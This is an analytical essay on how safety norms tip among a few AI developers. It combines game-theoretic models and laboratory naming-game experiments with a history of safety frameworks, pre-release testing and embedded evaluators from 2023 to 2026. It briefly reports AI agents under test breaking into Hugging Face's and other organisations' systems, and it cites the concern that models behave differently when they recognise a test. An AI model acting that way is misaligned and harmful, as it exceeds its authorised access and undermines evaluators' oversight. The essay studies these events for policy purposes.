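In these models, participants usually choose the best response to what others have recently done, but occasionally err. A firm might err because a new chief executive wants to experiment, or because it runs out of money for testing. One error normally has no lasting effect, since the firm returns to its best response. If enough firms err at the same time, the best response changes, and the group moves to the other equilibrium.

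Given enough time, the group will visit both equilibria. Kandori, Mailath and Rob show that, as errors become rarer, the group spends nearly all its time in the equilibrium that takes more simultaneous errors to leave, which economists call stochastically stable. In a game with two players and two actions, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium. Young reaches a similar result for people who see only a sample of past choices.

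The table applies this idea to the six firms, with *pL* and *q* as before. Each firm has a 10 per cent chance of erring in any period. The durations are average waits until enough firms err at once to change every firm's best response.

| Cost of protection | Protected rivals a firm needs | Errors that end full adoption | Duration of full adoption | Duration of no adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
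| 14 | 2 | 5 | 18,000 periods | 63 periods |
| 15 | 3 | 4 | 790 periods | 790 periods |
| 17 | 4 | 3 | 63 periods | 18,000 periods |

At a cost of 15, full adoption and no adoption are equally durable. Reducing the cost to 14 barely changes what firms pay, but it makes full adoption last nearly 300 times as long as no adoption. In a small industry, a modest subsidy may therefore protect an existing norm more than its effect on profits suggests.

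### Why small industries jump more often

At a cost of 15, the norm collapses if at least four of the six firms err together. The chance of this is 0.127 per cent per period. If the same proportion were needed in an industry of 60 firms, at least 40 would have to err together, and the chance of this is about 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶ per period. Even if firms reconsidered every second for the age of the universe, such a collapse would be very unlikely.

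The comparison holds across a range of error rates, although the durations vary enormously:

| Chance that a firm errs | At least 4 of 6 err | Average wait | At least 40 of 60 err |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0086% | 11,600 periods | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| 10% | 0.127% | 790 periods | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| 20% | 1.7% | 59 periods | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

These figures still overstate how durable the norm is among six firms, because they leave out cases where exactly three firms err. The outcome then depends on which firm reconsiders first. An adopter will leave and a firm that has just dropped the norm will return, so the industry is equally likely to lose the norm or keep it. Including these cases cuts the average wait at a 10 per cent error rate from 790 periods to about 120, or about 30 years if a period is three months.

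A norm can also erode as firms change their minds one at a time. In *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions*, Holehouse and Pollitt (2022) study Brock and Durlauf's model with a finite number of participants. Each participant reconsiders its choice at random times and takes into account its own small effect on the average choice. In the model, a group can stay near one equilibrium for a long time before moving to another.

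In the earlier worked example, 90 per cent adoption was stable in a very large group when the norm cost the average firm 0.2 more than it brought in. Under Holehouse and Pollitt's rules, six firms that all follow this norm will drop to one adopter after about 13 rounds on average, with each firm reconsidering once per round. Going from no adopters to five takes about 31 rounds. An industry of six therefore moves back and forth between the high and low equilibria, whereas with 600 firms high adoption would last about a trillion rounds.

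Holehouse and Pollitt also examine participants who care about everyone's payoff instead of only their own. These altruists agree more strongly on one choice but are also more likely to get stuck on the worse one.

### What can make large industries just as fragile

Large numbers offer less protection if firms respond mainly to a few close competitors. Ellison's paper shows that change can then spread quickly even through a large population. Suppose firms are arranged in a circle, and each adopts a norm if at least one of its two neighbours does. If two adjacent firms adopt by mistake, each gives the other a reason to continue. The firms on either side then join, and adoption spreads around the whole circle, whether it has six firms or 6,000.

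Firms may also err for the same reason. Suppose that in one period out of 50, a recession or a rival's surprise launch gives every firm a 50 per cent chance of dropping the norm. At least four of six firms would then drop it about once every 145 periods. At least 40 of 60 would do so about once every 7,400 periods, which is rare but no longer practically impossible. AI developers compete for the same investors and watch the same product launches, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

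An advantage of having only six firms is that when one skips a test, the others can ask why before they respond. If they learn that the cause was a temporary staff shortage, they have less reason to drop the norm themselves. In the models, firms react to what others did without asking whether it will happen again.

A norm in a small industry is therefore easier both to establish and to lose, since it takes only three determined firms to start it or three careless ones to end it. Full adoption today is weak evidence that the norm will survive, and an agreement that expires once every firm has joined would leave the norm unprotected. The six firms would be safer with a permanent arrangement for bringing members back after a lapse, even though none of them needs it in a normal year.

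### Small groups and AI ethics guidelines

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) use a related model to ask when AI researchers will follow ethical guidelines that nobody enforces. A 2019 survey had found at least 84 documents setting out principles for AI, but there was little evidence that such documents changed people's behavior.

Their model has 100 researchers in groups of up to 20, such as laboratories or university departments. Following a guideline costs a researcher a fraction *c* of their income. If too few members of a group follow it, everyone in the group loses a fraction *m* of their income with probability *r*. Researchers tend to copy those who are doing better and sometimes change their behaviour at random.

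Cooperation does better when groups are smaller, the cost is lower, the expected loss *rm* is larger and success requires a smaller share of the group. LaCroix and Mohseni were most struck by the effect of group size, which arises because a researcher's contribution matters only if the group would otherwise fall exactly one short. If half of all researchers follow the guideline and a group needs half its members to do so, the chance that a researcher's contribution matters is 50 per cent in a group of two, 31 per cent in a group of six and 18 per cent in a group of 20.

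Suppose the guideline costs a tenth of a researcher's income and failure would cost half of it on average. With groups of six, and leaving out the random changes, the model's payoffs imply a tipping share of about 20 per cent, above which adoption grows to about 63 per cent. With groups of 20, the chance that one researcher's choice decides the outcome is always too small to justify the cost, so adoption falls to zero from any starting point.

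Adoption stops at 63 per cent because researchers prefer to free-ride once their group is likely to succeed without them. In the interdependent security model, protection becomes more valuable each time a rival adopts it. Having few participants encourages adoption in both models, but only the second leads to full adoption.

LaCroix and Mohseni find that in some cases a mixture of cooperators and free-riders is stable, yet the population of researchers spends most of its time with almost nobody cooperating. Random changes move the population between these two states, as in the work of Kandori, Mailath and Rob.

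In the model, researchers act on the risk they perceive. An unlikely disaster has the same effect as a likely nuisance if *rm* is the same, and people who underestimate the danger may fail to cooperate when they should. LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that overstating the consequences may do less harm than understating them. But rival developers already have reason to distrust one another's warnings, so exaggeration could lower the risk they perceive.

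LaCroix and Mohseni recommend starting with modest, inexpensive guidelines in small, voluntary groups, and not combining many demands in one document. They describe these as tentative hypotheses. The advice also fits laboratories and professional associations better than it fits rival firms. In their model, cooperation spreads partly because researchers can see it succeeding in other groups. Six leading AI developers that share one reputation form a single group, so they have no other group to copy. Dividing them into smaller groups would not stop an accident in one from harming the rest.

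## What laboratory experiments show about tipping

In the models, a few determined firms can move a small industry from one equilibrium to the other. History is a poor test of this because nobody can rerun an industry's past with one more early adopter. Experimenters can repeat a game with groups of paid volunteers and vary the number of early adopters, although these games only partly resemble the adoption of a safety norm.

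### A minority that never gives way

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. A computer repeatedly paired members of each group at random. Both players saw the same photograph of a face and typed a name for it. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw what their partner had typed, but not who the partner was or how many people were in the group.

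Every group soon settled on one name. Accomplices of the researchers then typed a different name, whatever happened. In five groups the accomplices made up at most 21 per cent of members, and on average only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups they made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and at least 72 per cent of the other players switched. In one case, a single extra accomplice was enough to change the outcome from failure to success.

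The experiment locates the threshold only roughly, because it used ten groups and none had a minority between 21 and 25 per cent. It does show that a minority with no special power can overturn an established convention, and that a slightly smaller one can fail almost completely.

### Where the 25 per cent comes from

The researchers described their results for a general audience in *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, published by Atlas of Science. They warn in the original paper that 25 per cent is not a universal value, but people now often quote it as if it applied to any group.

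The prediction comes from a simple model in which each player remembers the names their last 12 partners typed and types the most common one. Centola and colleagues estimated this memory length from earlier experiments on the same website, and the rule correctly predicted about 80 per cent of players' choices. They found the threshold by simulation, but a short calculation gives the same answer.

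Let *C* be the share of the group that is committed to the new name, and let *y* be the chance that a randomly chosen partner types it. An uncommitted player types the new name if more than six of the last 12 partners did, and tosses a coin if exactly six did. Call the probability of this *G*(*y*). Adoption is then self-consistent when

*y* = *C* + (1 − *C*)*G*(*y*)

When *C* is 20 per cent, this equation has a low solution in which about 2 per cent of the uncommitted players use the new name at any time. When *C* is 24 per cent, about 7 per cent do. When *C* rises just above 24.2 per cent, the low solution disappears and nearly everyone switches.

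The 25 per cent threshold is therefore a fold. Without any committed players, the tipping share in this model is 50 per cent, because the two names are equally good. If a quarter of the players tried the new name but were free to change their minds, most would soon go back to the old one. Similarly, a quarter of an industry adopting a safety norm would not have the same effect as the accomplices unless those firms kept following it while it cost them money.

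The threshold also depends on the assumptions. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, it is just over 10 per cent if players remember only their last four partners, and about 40 per cent if they remember 100. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) finds a threshold of about 31 per cent for a memory of 25. If players earn twice as much by matching on the new name as on the old one, a committed minority of less than 10 per cent is enough.

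The opposite case, in which players earn more by matching on the old name, matters more for a costly norm. If they earn twice as much, the threshold is about 43 per cent by the calculation above. Centola and colleagues write that overcoming a bias towards the established convention requires "only marginally larger" minorities, which seems too optimistic for a bias of that size.

The size of the minority needed to change a convention also depends on who meets whom. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, modelled people who meet in groups instead of pairs. They found that a very small minority can be enough if people have a limited tendency to change their views, and that group size has a complex effect. The review *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) gives a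 range of 3.5 to 40 per cent for estimates of the necessary minority across the wider literature.

### Leaving a norm that has become harmful

The accomplices in the naming game were instructed to push for change. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied whether ordinary participants would start a change without such instructions. They recruited 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, and divided them into 54 "societies", most with 20 members. The students earned $36.10 on average, including $10 for turning up.

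In every period, each player chose blue or green and then met a random partner. At first everyone earned more from blue, so every society settled on it. In each period after that, every player who still earned more from blue had a 10 per cent chance of starting to earn more from green instead. Eventually nearly everyone would have been better off if the whole society had moved to green. But partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger for a player whose colour was rarer.

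The tipping share follows from these payoffs. Suppose a share *q* of the society chooses green, and the penalty for a mismatch is *p* times the share choosing the other colour. A player who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − *q* and then pays *p*(1 − *q*), so the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)². For a player who chooses blue, it is *pq*². If green also brings an extra benefit of *b*, it is the better choice when *q* is above

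0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*

A player might choose green before then to try to bring the change forward. Andreoni and colleagues use *γ* for the number of rounds by which a player expects to bring it forward. This expectation lowers the player's own threshold to 0.5 − 0.5(1 + *γ*)*b*/*p*. A player whose threshold is zero or less will go first.

This explains why a modest change in incentives could have a large effect. When the tipping share is 43 per cent, a player must expect to bring the change forward by about six rounds for going first to be worthwhile. When it is 30 per cent, one and a half rounds are enough. With the distribution of *γ* the researchers estimated from their data, about 1 per cent of players who prefer green would go first at the higher tipping share and about 55 per cent at the lower one.

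Each of the nine versions of the experiment had six societies:

| Version | Tipping share | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty for a mismatch | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
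| Ten players instead of 20 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early instigators | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows, which strongly supports the idea that a lower tipping share makes change more likely. In the other five rows, the tipping share was always 43 per cent, yet 16 of the 30 societies changed. The model can explain those changes only by assuming that the interventions raised *γ*, and the researchers estimated the size of that effect afterwards. Knowing the costs and benefits would not have been enough to predict what those societies did.

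### What helped, and what didn't

The poll took place in the fourteenth period, when about three-quarters of the players could be expected to prefer green. It worked although it changed nobody's payoffs, and although everyone already knew how fast preferences were shifting. The public information was about preferences in other societies that had played the same game, so it added little to what players could have worked out for themselves. Both interventions probably helped because players could see that everyone else was getting the same news. (For these two versions, VoxEU's *social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' summary of the published study, counts ten changed societies out of 12, one more than the working paper.)

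In most societies, instant feedback mainly showed would-be instigators that nearly everyone was still choosing blue, and they made fewer attempts than in the baseline. Publishing frequent adoption figures could similarly discourage early adopters in an industry while adoption is low, but a survey of firms' preferences might encourage them.

When players could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high for the group to abandon the norm. At first, players who still preferred blue chose high penalties. Later, even players who would have gained from a change raised the penalty, because they wanted to avoid the mismatches of a transition. Players who had just lost money through a mismatch were especially likely to raise it. Trade body members who set their own sanctions may likewise use them to protect existing industry practices.

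Most instigators, the players who went first, earned less than they would have if everyone had chosen blue throughout, even in societies that changed. They tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity. Rewarding the earliest instigators produced a group of them in every society, but only half of the societies changed, because the reward gave no incentive to the more hesitant players whose support the instigators needed.

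The smaller societies most resemble an industry with few firms. Change was more likely with ten players than with 20, but the transitions took a long time, and average earnings were the lowest of any version. Efferson (2021), in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, concludes that moving to a better equilibrium can do more harm than good if it takes too long.

### Preferences that nobody knows

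Players in Andreoni's experiment knew how preferences were changing, so harmful norms could persist even when nobody misunderstood what others wanted. *Everybody's doing it* (Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy, 2020) examined the effect of such misunderstanding. Its participants also faced social pressure to match others after the established choice had become a bad one, but the experiment varied whether they learned one another's preferences. If a bad norm survives simply because it is an equilibrium, this information should make little difference. If it survives because of pluralistic ignorance, the information should help to end it.

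The results supported pluralistic ignorance as an explanation for why bad norms persist. Such norms were more persistent when preferences were private and when social pressure was stronger. Kuran's account of hidden opposition to governments relies on the same mechanism, but experimenters, unlike historians, can reveal preferences in some groups and conceal them in others.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether a bad norm can survive once people know it is bad. This may be partly because players in Andreoni's baseline knew only the odds that others' preferences had changed. When the poll gave them an actual count, five of the six societies abandoned the norm. The sixth kept it, so information about preferences does not guarantee change when being out of step carries a large penalty.

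### When a choice becomes a badge

Efferson points out that conventions for naming a face or choosing a side of the road are unusually easy to tip. Swedish drivers stopped at 4.50 one morning in September 1967, moved to the right side of the road and drove on at 5.00. They all wanted to be on the same side as everyone else, and hardly any had a lasting attachment to the left.

Ehret and co-authors (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, tested what happens when people do have such an attachment. They ran a coordination game around the 2020 American elections. Once participants had established a norm, the researchers changed the incentives to push them towards a new one. Some groups chose between options with neutral labels, while others chose between options with partisan political images that had no effect on the payoffs.

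The groups with neutral labels were slow to form a norm but moved quickly to the new one after the intervention. The groups with political images formed a norm quickly, but the identity attached to the options prevented them from tipping at all after the intervention, and their continued disagreement cost them money.

Efferson uses thresholds to explain why this can happen. If people divide into two camps, their thresholds cluster at opposite ends of the scale, and there may be no tipping point between them. If each camp also values being different from the other, winning over one makes the other more determined. A safety norm could run into this problem if some firms advertised to customers and recruits that they don't follow such rules, because each new adopter would make refusal a more distinctive selling point. But firms have owners who notice losses, so they might give up an expensive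 identity sooner than voters would.

### Populations of language models

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery et al., 2024) reports naming game experiments with language models in place of people. Populations of models settled on a shared name without central direction and then kept it indefinitely. When the researchers added committed agents that always used another name, the whole population switched to that name once there were enough committed agents. With fewer, the uncommitted agents kept the established name.

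Models tended to favour some names over others, and overturning a favoured name took a larger committed minority. In populations of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the preference was so strong that the population abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports that passing through an intermediate convention can make a transition between two others easier.

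The results from these populations are evidence more about systems of interacting AI agents than about the companies that build them, because a language model choosing a name, unlike a firm, can't lose customers. But they make it even less plausible that a single threshold applies to every norm, since the threshold differed between two conventions in the same population playing the same game.

### How much carries over to firms

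In nearly all these experiments, people earned money for matching others. Nobody in the naming game could profit from being the only one to use the old name, whereas a firm that skips a test while its rivals run it may launch first. If firms face a prisoner's dilemma, a committed minority of any size would fail to persuade the rest to adopt the norm, so the experiments apply only to industries that are closer to a stag hunt.

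Even then, the size of the committed minority needed depends on the cost of following the norm. In the worked example of Brock and Durlauf's model, the low-adoption equilibrium disappears once 9 per cent of firms are committed to the norm, if following it has no net cost for the average firm. At a net cost of 0.2, this takes 13 per cent, and at 0.5 it takes 20 per cent. At 0.5, the high-adoption equilibrium does not exist without the committed firms, so adoption would collapse if they began to respond to costs like other firms.

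It is also unclear which firms would commit to the norm. The accomplices in the naming game had no stake in the outcome, and Andreoni's instigators risked a few dollars. A firm that follows a costly norm alone has to explain the expense to its investors, who can replace its management. Firms would probably need a contract or a law to create the commitment that was built into the naming game.

The main experiments also did not include an accident that could hurt the whole group. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021) studied a game with such a risk in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*. For 30 days, participants decided how much to contribute towards preventing a loss to the whole group. A higher risk produced stronger norms of cooperation, which eroded less when the risk changed. A higher risk had no such effect in the 2026 race experiment, perhaps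 because each player had a competitor to beat and only one attempt. AI developers also have rivals to beat, but they have time to learn what others expect of them, as Szekely's participants did.

Unlike the anonymous players, firms also know who their rivals are and can negotiate and sign contracts with them, which should make it easier to start a norm. But a player can type a new name in a second, whereas a firm that adopts outside testing has to find the staff, change its release schedule and get its lawyers' approval. A board may also judge its rivals by years of past conduct, and in the naming model longer memories raise the necessary minority towards 40 per cent. Among six firms, 25 per cent would be one and a half firms, so the practical question is whether one, two or three are needed.

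The benefit of making preferences public is more likely to carry over to firms than any specific percentage for the tipping threshold. The benefit appeared in two separate experiments, and it requires only that people misjudge, or are unsure of, what others want. But firms have more reason than students to lie in a poll, because claiming to favour a safety norm can earn them goodwill.

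## The record of AI developers, 2023 to 2026

More than once since 2023, several AI developers have adopted the same safety practice within days of each other. Outsiders have had to work out afterwards whether the developers influenced one another, whereas the researchers in the naming game knew who had started the change because they had hired people to start it.

### Influence, shocks and likeness

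Firms may adopt a norm together because they influence one another, as in the models, and only this influence can create a tipping share. They may instead react to the same outside event, such as an accident or a government deadline. They may also be so alike that they reach the same decision separately. The leading AI developers recruit from the same small pool of researchers and seek funding from many of the same investors.

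The economist Charles Manski explained in 1993 why data on behaviour often cannot separate these causes. Suppose an accident gives every firm a reason to do more outside testing, and firms also respond to one another. Firm *i* then does *y*ᵢ weeks of testing:

*y*ᵢ = *βȳ* + *S* + *u*ᵢ

Here *ȳ* is the industry's average, *β* is the strength of influence, *S* is the number of weeks the accident would add by itself, and *u*ᵢ stands for the firm's own circumstances, which average out to zero. Averaging both sides gives

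*ȳ* = *S*/(1 − *β*)

If the accident adds four weeks and *β* is one half, the average is eight weeks. It is also eight weeks if the accident adds eight and the firms ignore one another. Comparing the firms doesn't help, because they differ only by *u*ᵢ in both cases. Manski called this the reflection problem, because someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together can't tell from the movement alone which one makes the other move. Brock and Durlauf later showed that researchers can use the curved response in models like theirs to separate influence from a shared cause, but they need data on many groups in different conditions.

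Half a dozen AI developers form only one small group, which limits how strong the evidence for influence among them can be. Suppose three of six firms had close contact with an early adopter, the other three had none, and three of the six then adopted the norm. The strongest evidence for influence would be that the adopters were exactly the three with contact. Chance alone would produce that match one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to pick three firms out of six. If only two of the three adopters had contact, the evidence would be very weak, because chance would produce a match at least that close half the time.

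Other evidence depends less on numbers. If every firm learned of an accident at the same time and none acted for weeks, but several then acted within hours of the first, the timing suggests that they were responding to that firm rather than to the accident. Firms' stated reasons are most credible when they are unflattering. A company that writes that it may lower its safeguards if a rival does is easier to believe than one that says it adopted a practice out of concern for the public. A norm that lasts after the pressure behind it has gone may be sustaining itself, although firms may also be following it out of habit.

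### Published safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework for detecting and handling serious risks in its models, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies later made the same promise.

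Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's company xAI published safety policies in the first ten days of February 2025, although xAI's was a draft. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, last updated its comparison of these policies.

The number of companies with safety frameworks rose from 3 to 12, with much of the increase just before a deadline. After the deadline it stopped rising, with 8 of the 20 signatories still lacking one. If the companies had only been influencing one another, adoption would have been more gradual, with each new adopter persuading another company or two. The deadline is the simpler explanation, though the companies may have influenced one another earlier, when they decided whether to sign at Seoul.

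The companies also seem to have copied only the practice of having a framework. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent, so each company had better examples available that it did not follow.

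Those scores cover companies' written policies, and their actions are harder to measure. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed developers for an index of their safety practices. Anthropic received the highest overall grade that summer, a C+. xAI had promised to finish its draft safety policy within three months but took six.

A dispute over Anthropic's policy shows how much compliance depends on someone outside the company who knows the facts. In November 2026 METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra compared the report with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Nobody outside the company could have raised the question without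 METR's access. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. For those companies, publishing a framework is no longer a norm in the sense used here, so their continuing to do it is little evidence of influence. Legislators dropped compulsory outside audits from the bill before it passed, which left outside assessment voluntary. But the law requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. This makes it easier for rivals, staff and journalists to see which developers skip outside assessment, and stigma depends on that visibility.

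### Testing before release

OpenAI says it has supported outside testing of unreleased models since GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023. Two years later it told the Future of Life Institute that the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had helped test its o3 model, and that assessors had received early versions as well as the final candidates. An observer counting the firms that had adopted outside testing would have counted OpenAI.

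METR described the same tests less favourably. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time to test o3 than the earlier o1 and thought more effort might have elicited better performance from the model. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

Other lapses that year involved the reports on safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report the following month. A missing report does not prove that a company skipped the tests, but rivals see only the report, so they base their expectations on it. Three of the five leading American developers had a lapse within about four months. Each lapse may have made the next less conspicuous,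 or the same competition may have been rushing all three.

In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had run its own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed (PYMNTS, *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*). Each published criticisms of the other, so at least two rivals were willing to be judged by a competitor. But the models were already public, and the tests did not cover OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-5.

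By early 2026, outside assessors had begun to examine models that companies used only internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its unedited written reasoning. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. xAI did not take part. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its current models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research.

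By 2026, evaluators considered tests just before release inadequate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, the danger depends partly on how the company monitors the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A developer could therefore follow the older norm of testing just before release and still miss the risks that worried evaluators most.

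### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some developers have written down what they will do if others are less careful. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

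The clause puts in writing a firm's best response when rivals lower their safeguards, and it matches how a firm in a stag hunt would respond. No corresponding clause raises safeguards when rivals raise theirs.

The clause also makes the norm fragile on paper. In the earlier example of six firms with a shared risk, a firm kept up its precautions with as many as two careless rivals, whereas one is enough to allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards. If each of five rivals had an independent 10 per cent chance of a careless release in any year, OpenAI could invoke the clause in 41 per cent of years. The requirement to remain more protective than the careless firm limits how far safeguards could fall. If every developer had that requirement and obeyed it, no two of them could undercut each other. But if one developer lacked it, the rest could still lower their safeguards to just above that developer's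 level.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written similar clauses before OpenAI did. In October 2024, Anthropic noted that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 made its adoption depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar measures. Within about six months, three leading developers had reserved the right to do less if their rivals did. They may have copied one another, or their lawyers may have reached the same conclusion as competition intensified. Either way, these passages are better evidence of strategic complementarity than the frameworks' promises, because a company gains no goodwill by admitting that its precautions depend on its rivals'.

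Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so its clause may not survive in this form.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Even the original 2023 policy had allowed for an extreme emergency in which a reckless actor was racing ahead. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The month before, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had published an essay on the risks of AI. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads it as saying that other developers will go ahead regardless. If that is Amodei's view, Anthropic retreated because of what he expected rivals to do, and he need not have changed his mind about how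 dangerous the technology was.

Unlike OpenAI's condition, Anthropic's concerns its own place in the race rather than what its rivals do about safety. Only one developer can have a significant lead, so if every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would ever pause. None would pause when the race was close, which is when developers take the greatest risks in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

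The clause permits Anthropic to keep going but does not require it to. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic did not make the delay conditional on other companies delaying too. In Granovetter's terms, it behaved like a firm with a low threshold for a six-week delay, though it might not accept a six-month one.

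### The pledges of September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got into outside organisations' systems during tests. Two METR researchers and a colleague from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered less reliable than people.

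On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge that day.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluators, links to posts on X in which the heads of five companies supported the idea. The order of the posts is unusually clear because the number in a post's address encodes the time at which it appeared. Musk's post came about an hour after Amodei's, Altman's two and a half hours after Amodei's, and one by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind nine hours after Amodei's. Satya Nadella of Microsoft posted the next evening. Two months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face,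 and about two and a half weeks since investigators had published the details. The executives had all known about the summer's events for some time, so Amodei's post is the likeliest reason the others spoke up that weekend, though supporting something on X takes little effort.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the evaluators' letter, which appeared on 18 September. The signatories ask developers to give evaluators access equivalent to that of their own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data. They want evaluators to control what they write, subject only to short delays while the company removes material such as trade secrets. They also want evaluators to be protected from retaliation and to have no other significant business with the company. They call for several evaluating organisations in each company, so that the public can see where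 the evaluators disagree.

The forum published its conditions within a week, which gave outsiders something to measure the pledges against. The first arrangement fell short of those conditions. That same day, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Tom's Guide points out that the two already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

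On 22 September, OpenAI set out its own terms for safety assessments, which included time for a developer to fix problems before an assessor published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A week later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump in which they promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. An auditor who visits once a year would satisfy that wording, so a company could keep the accord and still break Altman's promise.

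### What the evaluators received

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six-member team works at Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

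A separate METR study shows how much a company's control over what outside reviewers publish can matter. METR spent 11 weeks examining how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic let METR publish this finding, though it was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But some of the evidence behind METR's conclusions about risk was left out. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have shown others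 how to go faster.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Evaluator and developer | What it can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, tests and internal use of agreed models, over four months | Interviews only with staff OpenAI has approved |
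| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected safety tests, over six weeks | No published results on unreleased models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

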